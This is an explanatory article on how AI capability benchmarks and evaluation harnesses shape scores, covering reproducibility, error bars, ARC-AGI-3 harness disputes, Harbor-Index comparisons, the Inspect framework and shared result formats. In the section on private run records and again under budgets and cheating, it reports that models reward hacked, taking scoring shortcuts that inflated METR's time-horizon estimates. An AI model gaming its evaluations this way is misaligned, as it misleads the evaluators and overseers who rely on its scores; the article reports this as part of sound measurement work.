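# Shared evaluation harnesses and common benchmarks as a public method for measuring AI capabilities

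## What are capability evaluations, benchmarks and harnesses?

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, such as whether it can find a security hole in a web server. It differs from a test of behaviour, which measures what the system tends to do, such as whether it would refuse to find one for a stranger. The companies that build the largest AI models run capability evaluations during training and again before release, partly to measure improvement and partly to check whether the model has become dangerous. Most of the testing happens inside these companies, which publish some of the scores.

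A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A harness is the software around the model during the test: the prompts, the tools, the memory, the rules for retrying a failed step, the loop that keeps the process running, and often the code that runs the tasks and calculates the score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 such software packages, calls the benchmark the "what" of an evaluation and the harness the "how". The distinction is easy to overlook because people usually quote a score with the benchmark's name and don't mention the harness.

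### From one task to one score

Suppose a small open-source library has a function that counts the days between two dates. A user complains that the count is one day short whenever the period includes 29 February. The task is to fix the bug.

The date bug is an invented example, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a benchmark called FrontierCode with 150 tasks of this type. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model.) Each task gives the model a copy of a real code repository and a description of one problem, and the model must produce a finished change to the code without human help. For the date bug, the benchmark's builders would write the problem description and a handful of hidden tests, each containing a pair of dates and the correct number of days between them.

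The harness starts an isolated computing environment, puts the repository in it, and sends the model a prompt with the complaint and a list of available commands. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so when its output contains a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and sends back the contents. When the output contains an edit, the harness applies it, and if the edited code crashes, the harness returns the error message. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or hits a limit on time or text.

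A bare model gets none of this. It receives one prompt and gives one answer, which is enough to correct a faulty function pasted into the prompt but not to find a bug somewhere in four hundred files. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how testing moved from the first kind of task to the second, and says the harness can determine whether a capability appears in an evaluation at all. Tools make some difference even on plain questions. Anthropic reports that its new model scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions across dozens of subjects. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, left tests of tool-using agents out of the scope of its best-practice document, partly because designing the harness and the isolated environment raises extra questions of method.

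A tester can therefore use a standard harness, which stays the same for every model in the comparison, or a native harness, which a developer builds for its own models. A native harness is often better for elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance, while a standard harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models.

Once the model has finished working on the date bug, the scorer runs the hidden tests on the revised code. If they all pass, the attempt counts as a success.

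Quite a lot can go wrong in grading. A model might fix the leap-year error and also make the function raise an error when someone enters 31 April. If a hidden test expects the old behaviour, the attempt fails. Anthropic reports failures of roughly this kind on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer programming tasks, where the hidden tests often fit a single reference solution and reject other valid ones. FrontierCode's grader also fails any change to a file outside the scope of the task, even a correct and helpful one. As a result, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort and worse at high effort, where it occasionally added things like a comment in a neighbouring file. A maintainer who has to review every line might count that as a lack of capability, but someone who wants to know whether the model can repair software probably wouldn't. This is the problem of construct validity, the degree to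 which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Anthropic's engineers call each attempt at a task a trial, and the complete record of a trial, including every output and tool call, a transcript. Testers run several trials of each task because the same model can produce different output each time. For example, a model might pass the date task in 7 out of 10 trials. If the benchmark has 50 tasks with 10 trials each, and the model passes 300 of the 500 trials, its score is 60%.

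The error bar is harder than it looks. If every trial were an independent coin flip with a 60% chance of success, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

But the trials come in groups of ten on the same task. At the opposite extreme, the model would solve each task either every time or never. Rerunning the same 50 tasks would then give exactly 60% again, with no error. As an estimate of how the model would do on *other* tasks of this kind, though, the score would rest on only 50 independent observations, and the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points. So a reader needs to know whether an error bar is for reruns of the same tasks or for performance on other tasks like them.

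Real benchmarks fall between the extremes. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from scientific work, and for two-thirds of them, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on this benchmark, about double its figure for the similar-sized Terminal-Bench 4.0, and attributes most of it to the tasks and little to variation between runs. NIST, the US standards agency, tested a statistical model on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases the statistical model estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. But Zhao and colleagues found that only 22.8% of the harnesses they studied quantify the uncertainty of a score in any way.

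### What developers do before a release

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes in general terms how the big developers use these tests. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so this is the industry's account of its own testing. It mainly covers tests for severe dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyber attacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

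The least demanding method is a relative capability assessment, which takes days. The developer runs the new model on benchmarks and compares it with an older model that it has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer may not need to test its biology capabilities further. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can use a bottleneck assessment, which tests for a specific skill that experts think an amateur would lack and need in order to cause a catastrophe, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying. A threat simulation assessment covers a large part of the dangerous scenario, using safe substitutes. Novices might attempt a series of laboratory steps, some with the model's help and some without, and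 the difference in their success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that they are feasible for every model.

Developers use the results in what they call frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, a company names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, and the assessment has to establish whether a new model has any of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers thresholds and test methods for cyber attacks. According to the Forum, most developers keep the people who assess the models separate from those who build them. This helps objectivity, but both groups still work for the same company, which decides how to act on the results.

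The Forum acknowledges that developers often do too little to assess whether benchmarks are valid, and that different developers may implement and score the same benchmark inconsistently. This inconsistency makes results harder to compare unless somebody carefully standardises the procedure.

For example, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its card of 1 September 2026 in-house. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested the model's ability to do AI research, and the companies behind two coding benchmarks ran those tests in their own harnesses. For rival models, Anthropic generally used results published by their developers or on public leaderboards.

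The level of detail varies a lot between benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic gives the number of tasks (66), the trials per task, the harness (its own Claude Code, in a stripped-down mode), the effort setting and the standard error. The entry for SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, gives the score, the number of trials and one sentence about where the problems come from, but doesn't include the harness. The summary table lists Anthropic's new model at 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%, but readers can't tell from the card alone how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the way each company tests.

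Earlier reports, including those from other companies, were uneven too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and found that each included some useful details the others lacked. Scores from a single company can also be hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the policies, graders and datasets in its safety evaluations change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards directly with the new ones.

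### What can be private

An evaluation can be private in several ways, and a developer can make it public in one of them while keeping it private in the others.

The tasks can be private. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in a physics benchmark called CritPt, then reported scores on the corrected internal version. Outsiders can't check the corrections, though they may all be right. A decent reason to hide tasks is that published ones can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, which is called contamination.

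The harness can be private even when every task is on the internet. In *Building on evaluation quicksand*, a 2024 Interconnects blog post, Nathan Lambert complained that labs published their models' scores but not all of the prompts and settings that produced them, so he had to rerun evaluations on his own setup each time to understand the results.

Access to a model can be restricted. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable, but the public can try to reproduce only the Fable score.

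Finally, the records of the runs can be private, and some errors in a score can't be corrected without them. OpenAI describes how METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.4, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then examined the successful runs and found that some came from reward hacking, where the model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

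### What a public method would need

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* defines repeatability as agreement between measurements made with the same procedure, operators, equipment and place over a short time, and reproducibility as agreement between measurements made by different operators in different places. If Anthropic tests the date bug on Monday and Tuesday and gets the same pass rate, the result is repeatable. If a university follows the same procedure and gets the same rate, the result is reproducible.

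On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for Claude Fable 5, while the public leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5%. Anthropic attributes the differences to noise, which seems fair because its own scores have standard errors of around two points and the leaderboard's come from fewer trials. Both sets of results were produced with Claude Code, so they don't show how changing the harness would affect the scores.

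Calibration deals with results that don't match. IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), a glossary for accredited laboratories, describes its first step as establishing how an instrument's readings relate to the values of a measurement standard, with the uncertainties of both. Put a certified 20 kg weight on a bathroom scale, see 20.4, and you know how to read the scale from then on, at least near 20 kg. AI evaluation has no certified weight. The nearest candidate is a reference model, a frozen model that every laboratory tests, so that differences in score reveal differences between the laboratories. (Machine-learning papers also use "calibration" for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which is a separate subject.)

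With these terms in hand, "public method" can have a working definition. A method of evaluation is public, in the sense that matters from here on, if it meets four conditions:

1. The procedure is published.
2. Outsiders can carry it out.
3. Independent results agree within a stated error.
4. Outsiders can find and correct its mistakes.

Without a published procedure, "60% on the date benchmark" has no definite meaning, because the reader doesn't know how many trials there were, which tools the model had, or what counted as a pass.

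Publishing an evaluation method is not enough if nobody else can follow it. Others may lack access to the model or the money to run the evaluation. On FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long programming projects, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one task, and the standard procedure calls for five trials of each of 34 tasks.

The third condition is needed because two careful teams can follow the same written procedure and still get 60% and 70%, perhaps because the procedure didn't specify a time limit. It includes the words "within a stated error" because, without a stated error, people can argue that any two scores agree or disagree.

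Agreement between laboratories doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If one of the hidden tests for the date bug has the wrong number of days in it, every laboratory will fail the same correct solution, and their results will agree. Faults like this are common. When Anthropic ran ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild 200 existing programs, it dropped 34 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. OpenAI revised the Astra card's results on a set of health evaluations 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluations. Both companies deserve credit for disclosing these faults, but each was correcting its own work, and the fourth condition is that somebody else could have corrected it.

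Current practice falls short of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". If developers agreed on harnesses, adopted common benchmarks and calibrated their results against one another, would that turn a private practice into a public method, or would it only make the private numbers look more alike?

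## How much of a score comes from the harness?

A common harness matters only if the choice of harness changes the scores. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds and runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

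The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Humans can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that gets through a level by trying everything scores lower than one that finds the solution in few actions.

Both harnesses give the model all the information it needs to solve a game, but they differ in what the model remembers between moves. The Standard harness lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue without the full record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as the "apples-to-apples"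 comparison across companies. Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is therefore the score to compare with other companies' Standard scores, while its 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness shows how well it plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

The two headline figures also come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran all six settings in both harnesses:

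| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The harness's effect on Astra's score therefore depends on the effort setting. It is 36 points at one setting and 80 at another. The effort setting moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, probably partly because a score of 98% leaves little room for improvement. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks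 of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

With the Standard harness, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. There may be a real reason for this, or it may be luck. We can't tell which from the table, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run and not average across runs.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That result comes from the Provider Adapter at max effort, so the claim that Astra beats people at learning new games depends on the harness too.

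In July, OpenAI had looked into why memory matters so much, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

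OpenAI then retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI ran this test on its own model and gave a score only for the two settings together, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. But ARC Prize, which doesn't sell a model, later got results for Astra that point the same way.

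### Nine models in two harnesses

A game that requires learning from earlier moves is about the worst case for a harness that discards information. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider mix of work, with 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, all running on Harbor, an open software library. Nine models attempted each task once with Terminus-2, a plain harness that works with any company's model, and once with a harness from a model developer.

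| Model | Second harness | Score there | Score with Terminus-2 | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 28.0% | 19.5% | +7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 20.7% | 15.9% | +4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 13.4% | 11.0% | +2 |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude Code | 8.5% | 9.8% | −1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 6.1% | 8.5% | −2 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 3.7% | 6.1% | −2 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Claude Code | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0 |
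| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Claude Code | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0 |

The top five models rank in the same order with Claude Code and Terminus-2. MiniMax M3 moves from eighth place with Claude Code to sixth with Terminus-2, but it solved only two more tasks, five instead of three, and I wouldn't expect anyone to choose a model based on that difference.

 

The changes at the top are larger. GPT-5.5 solves seven more tasks with Codex, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 doubles from three tasks to six. Even GPT-5.5's gain of 8.5 points is uncertain, because the standard error of the difference would be about 6.6 points if its two runs were independent samples. Both runs used the same tasks, which probably makes the true error smaller, but one attempt per task isn't enough to tell how much of the gain would remain in a rerun.

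Shi and colleagues label the second harness "native" for all nine models, which is a bit misleading because six of them come from other companies but ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. Of those six, one did better than in the first harness, two stayed the same and three did worse. The three models that ran in their own company's harness all did better. This fits the idea that a harness suits the models it was built for. But those three are also the strongest models in the table, and strong models may gain more from a richer harness.

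The differences also have more ordinary causes. Terminus-2 only lets a model type commands into a terminal and has no built-in tools for images or the web. It takes the model through planning, execution and completion in a fixed order, while Codex and Claude Code let the model go back and correct itself. On matched tasks, 42% of attempts ran out of time with Terminus-2, compared with 26% with the developers' harnesses.

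The same team ran a much larger experiment with eight models, 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks, three times each. Every model used both Terminus-2 and its own company's harness. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst model was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harness.

That ratio depends heavily on which models are in the experiment. These eight ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5-nano, a gap that is obvious without a careful benchmark. People argue about the top models, where the gaps are small. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the table above, the harness made at least as much difference as the model, with an average difference of about 6.7 points between harnesses and about 5.5 between models.

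### When the leader changes

A simple statistical model helps to separate these effects:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how far a model's average score across harnesses is above or below the average for all models. The harness effect is how much a harness raises or lowers scores on average across models. The interaction is how much a harness's effect on a particular model differs from that average effect, and noise is the variation between reruns.

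Take two invented models, A and B, and ignore noise for now:

| | Standard harness | Native harness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| Mean | 62 | 68 | 65 |

Models A and B both average 65, so both model effects are zero. The standard harness lowers scores by 3 points, and native harnesses raise them by 3. These effects alone would give both models a score of 62 on the standard harness. A scores 60 and B scores 64, so the interaction is −2 for A and +2 for B. On native harnesses, the interaction is +2 for A and −2 for B.

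B therefore leads by 4 points on the standard harness and A leads by 4 on native ones, so each company can truthfully say it has the better model. With two models and two harnesses, the leader changes whenever the interaction is larger than the model effect. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the model effect is 2.7 points either way and the interaction is 0.9, so GPT-5.5 leads in both columns.

Noise makes this harder to establish. The interaction is the sum of two of the four scores minus the sum of the other two, divided by four. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 2²) / 4 = 1 point, so an interaction of 2 points is reasonably convincing. If each score's standard error is 4 points, the interaction's is 2 points, as large as the interaction itself. With only one run in each cell, the interaction can't be separated from the noise.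 ARC Prize's results have this problem, and Harbor-Index's mostly do too.

The July dispute produced the closest real example of A and B. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had been far ahead of Sol on the official harness. But Sol's score comes from the public games, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Opus 5's as a verified score, which ARC Prize takes from a separate, semi-private set. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, which would favour Sol's case, yet on the official harness Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%). Nobody can confidently convert one score into the other, so it is unclear whether Sol now leads.

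### Budgets and cheating

A harness also limits how long a model can keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of this limit on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. According to OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 59% is a relative gain or percentage points, and "up to" means it was the largest gain. Still, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have had no good grounds for saying what the model couldn't do.

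OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. If an attack works in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker who can keep trying would pay about 20 × $50 = $1,000 for a success. Many people could afford that, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

Evaluators don't always keep to their stated budgets, either. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but the cheapest Astra run is listed at $17,332. There may be a good reason for the exception, but anyone following the written policy would have stopped every Astra run early.

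Scores can also change after the model has finished, depending on how evaluators count cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by more than half when METR excluded reward hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours under different rules for counting cheating, a more than twentyfold range. Two laboratories using the same harness code could therefore publish very different scores if they disagreed about those rules.

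### Which harness for which claim?

OpenAI's playbook, from May 2026, starts from what the tester wants to claim, and distinguishes three kinds of claim.

If a claim is about the most a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a certain kind of cyber attack, the tester should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably be expected to have. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should call it a lower bound. OpenAI treats avoidable weakness in the setup as a measurement failure, because a harness that prevents a model from showing a skill can't establish that the model lacks it.

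In a controlled comparison, such as one between two models, the tasks, scoring and budget should stay fixed. The tester can use one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. OpenAI gives METR as an example. METR applies the same few harnesses to all the models in a batch, and it re-tested models when it changed its test suite.

Testing a claim about the strength of safeguards, the filters and monitors around a model, requires yet another setup. The tester should try the strongest attack that the assumed attacker could credibly mount, including any harness that attacker would build. OpenAI notes that the tester's budget should also match the attacker's. Too small a budget makes the safeguards look better than they are, and too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

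This scheme is sensible, but OpenAI's suggestion of its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents would need some care. Anyone can inspect Codex CLI, and using it for every model would hold the setup fixed. But in the Harbor-Index results, three of the six non-Anthropic models run with Anthropic's harness did worse than they did with Terminus-2. A harness made by one competitor may suit that company's models best, even when every model uses it.

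OpenAI's objection to the ARC-AGI-3 harness is a version of the same complaint. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that discards the reasoning applies the same rule to every model, but it does more harm to a model that relies on that reasoning. People also disputed whether the models had been tested under the same rules. The Decoder reports that the main disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's already offered.

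One objection to native harnesses is that they compare products rather than models. If a company's score goes up, its model may have improved, or its engineers may have written better software around the old one. In the extreme case, the builders put what they know about the task into the harness, so that it contains the solution. For example, The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

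François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Under this rule, harnesses can use different code as long as they all meet the same conditions.

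Chollet's rule works well for the Duke case, but it doesn't resolve the point about products, because compaction is a general feature that some companies will build better than others. Which score is relevant depends on the claim. As an estimate of what Astra can do, 62.7% is too low, because the same model at the same effort scored 98.6% with features that OpenAI sells to its customers. The higher score is the relevant one for a buyer or somebody assessing the dangers. But a researcher who wants to know how much of the progress since Sol came from the model needs to compare both on the same harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous rise.

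Reporting scores from both harnesses is therefore better than choosing one, and ARC Prize's policy is to do this, with a label for each harness. The two Astra runs at max effort cost about $43,000 together, but a full run of Harbor-Index costs $333 for GPT-5.5 in both harnesses, so for many benchmarks cost is a weak reason to report only one score.

Scores also need to be reported with the harness that produced them. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology site TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the first came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* table, with entries up to 20 November 2026, has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and none for the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. The second figure matches only the Provider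 Adapter runs, so readers who compare scores in that column could repeat TNW's mistake.

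## Which evaluation tools and formats are already shared?

Researchers already share task formats, software that runs the tasks, result formats, and reports that explain the results to readers. This is some of the work needed to get everyone to agree on what a results table should include, such as the harness used, and then to report it.

### Formats for tasks

Harbor, the library used for the comparison of nine models in two harnesses, began as software for a single benchmark, Terminal-Bench, and now provides a common format for many. A Harbor task consists of an instruction (such as the complaint about the date bug), an environment to work in, tests, and a working solution.

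The main benefit of a common format is that connecting benchmarks to harnesses takes less code. If every benchmark has its own format, connecting m benchmarks to n harnesses can take m × n separate pieces of code. With a common format, each benchmark needs one adapter to translate its tasks and each harness needs one connection, for a total of m + n. According to Shi and colleagues, Harbor had adapters for more than 80 benchmarks and connections for 22 harnesses in May 2026, so about 100 pieces of code could replace 1,760.

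Translating a benchmark can change it, though. To check for this, the Harbor team ran the same model in the same harness on the original and adapted versions and compared the average scores. Some changes are deliberate. For example, Harbor lets the model use tools and write files on Humanity's Last Exam, so Harbor scores on that benchmark aren't comparable with scores for plain answers.

Other problems are accidents. Human reviewers audited the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. One SWE-bench Pro task checked log messages for a format that the instruction never specified. On four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, Harbor's own adapter never triggered the simulated events that the scorer was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. Judged only by their scores, those four tasks looked very hard. A handful of tasks like this is easy to miss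 when comparing averages.

A common task format helps most with the first two conditions for a public method: the procedure is published, and outsiders can carry it out. It also helps with the fourth, because the adapters are open and anyone can look for another case like GAIA2, but it doesn't ensure that the tasks themselves are good.

### Software that runs the tasks

Three widely used general harnesses are lm-evaluation-harness (from the non-profit research group EleutherAI), HELM (from Stanford University) and Inspect (from UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs). In a simple question-and-answer test, each one loads the questions, puts them into a prompt template, sends them to the model, extracts the answers and calculates a score.

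Harnesses can score even a multiple-choice test differently. A harness can check which letter the model writes or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, and a model may do well under one rule and badly under the other. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, and attributes the difference to the harnesses. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts such differences at up to 20 points for nominally identical evaluations.

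Inspect is the easiest of the three to follow step by step, because UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes short, complete examples. In one of them, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The evaluation has five components:

1. The dataset contains the challenges. Each has a prompt, files and the correct flag.
2. The solver is whatever produces an answer. Here it is a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command, reads the output and tries again. The model can submit up to three answers and exchange up to 30 messages.
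3. The sandbox is an isolated Linux machine where the commands run, so that a model that does something destructive only damages a disposable copy.
4. The scorer checks whether the correct flag appears in the submitted answer.
5. The log records the run. According to UK AISI's documentation, it includes the model, the solver and its settings, every input, output and score, and the number of tokens used.

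A tester starts the evaluation with one command that names the task and the model. The score also depends on settings such as the number of submissions allowed. If each submission has an independent 30% chance of being right, the model passes 30% of the time with one submission and 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time with three. Two laboratories could therefore run this evaluation in Inspect on the same model and report scores about 36 points apart.

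Inspect can use a model to grade answers that are hard to check automatically. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, so when testers compare two models this way, a difference in scores can come from the grading as well as the answers.

The tester can also replace the simple loop with Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI and leave the dataset, sandbox and scorer as they are. This makes it fairly easy to report scores from both a standard and a native harness. UK AISI's *Evals* also lists Harbor benchmarks that run inside Inspect, so a team that picks one of these tools can still use the other.

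### How harnesses fail

Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues (bug reports, requests and questions that users post on a project's public page) from the 57 harnesses they studied. They checked a language model's labels against their own on a sample of 377, then used the model to classify the issues. Of the 16,560 issues about running evaluations, 41.4% arose at the stage where the harness loads the model, the data and the scoring references. The most common causes were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs and outputs (17.2%). Only 8.3% came from code that ran normally but calculated the wrong result.

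These percentages count complaints without weighting them by severity, and the 8.3% is probably the most serious group for anyone who relies on scores. A harness that crashes gets fixed or abandoned, but one that returns a plausible wrong number may keep doing so for years because users don't report errors they haven't noticed.

A bug in Hugging Face's Evaluate library is a good example. One function was meant to compare the area that a vision model marks in a picture with the correct area. If TP is the number of correctly marked pixels, FP the number of wrongly marked ones and FN the number missed, the formula is

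overlap score = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

The code left out false positives (FP). If a model marks 80 of the 100 correct pixels and 60 wrong ones, its score should be 80/160 = 0.5, but the function returned 80/100 = 0.8. A model that marked the whole picture would have got a perfect score. A user with an independent implementation found the mistake.

The open-source model Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia benchmark in lm-evaluation-harness when one program ran the model and 0.070 when another did, because the two programs split and generated text in incompatible ways. So a report that names the harness, model and benchmark can still leave out the setting that most affects the score. Distributing the harness in a container, which packages it with the software it depends on, would remove some of these differences, but only 12 of the 57 projects provide one.

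Most of what is known about these failures comes from public issue pages, which is a point in favour of open harnesses. Inspect's changelog, for example, lists UK AISI's fix for blank answer choices that shifted the letters of the other choices. But people who find a mistake can't always correct it. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* describes how outsiders can report a fault in Inspect's main collection of ready-made evaluations and upload the logs that demonstrate it, but only pre-approved contributors can change the code. That seems a reasonable way to run a large project, though it leaves outsiders dependent on the maintainers for corrections.

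### What frontier developers use

There is good evidence that outside evaluators share software. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* quotes a METR engineer who calls the Inspect framework "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations, and reports that other government institutions have adopted it. Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, replaced its own framework with Inspect. One reason, according to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, was that Apollo expected Inspect to add features, such as secure sandboxes, that Apollo would have needed months to build.

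UK AISI's account names no frontier developer as a user of Inspect. The account lists only examples, so frontier developers may still use Inspect, but it provides no evidence that they do.

Frontier developers contribute some of the shared tools. UK AISI lists Anthropic's Petri among the frameworks that work with Inspect, though Petri tests hypotheses about alignment, so it is for studying behaviour rather than capability. The full version of the flag-finding example is called "gdm_intercode_ctf". The prefix presumably stands for Google DeepMind, which would make it a capability test that began at a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also make the coding agents that Inspect can run, but Meridian Labs wrote the package that connects Claude Code and Codex CLI to Inspect.

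None of this shows which software produced the scores in a developer's release report. Some entries, such as the one for SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's September card, don't name the software, although naming it and its version would take only one line per benchmark.

### A common record for results

Every Eval Ever is a format and a public database for evaluation results. It doesn't run tests. Its builders come from universities, companies including IBM and Hugging Face, and other groups. They wanted results from any harness, leaderboard or paper to fit into one type of record.

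The record for the invented score of 60% on the date benchmark would start with the source, including whether the developer or somebody else ran the test and whether the number came from an actual run or a published table. It would then identify the model and whether the tester reached it through a company's servers or ran it locally. Next, it would list the settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the number of samples and the text that makes the model stop. Finally, it would give the score with its unit, its possible range, whether higher is better, and the standard error if there is one. An optional second file can store each prompt, answer, tool call and individual score.

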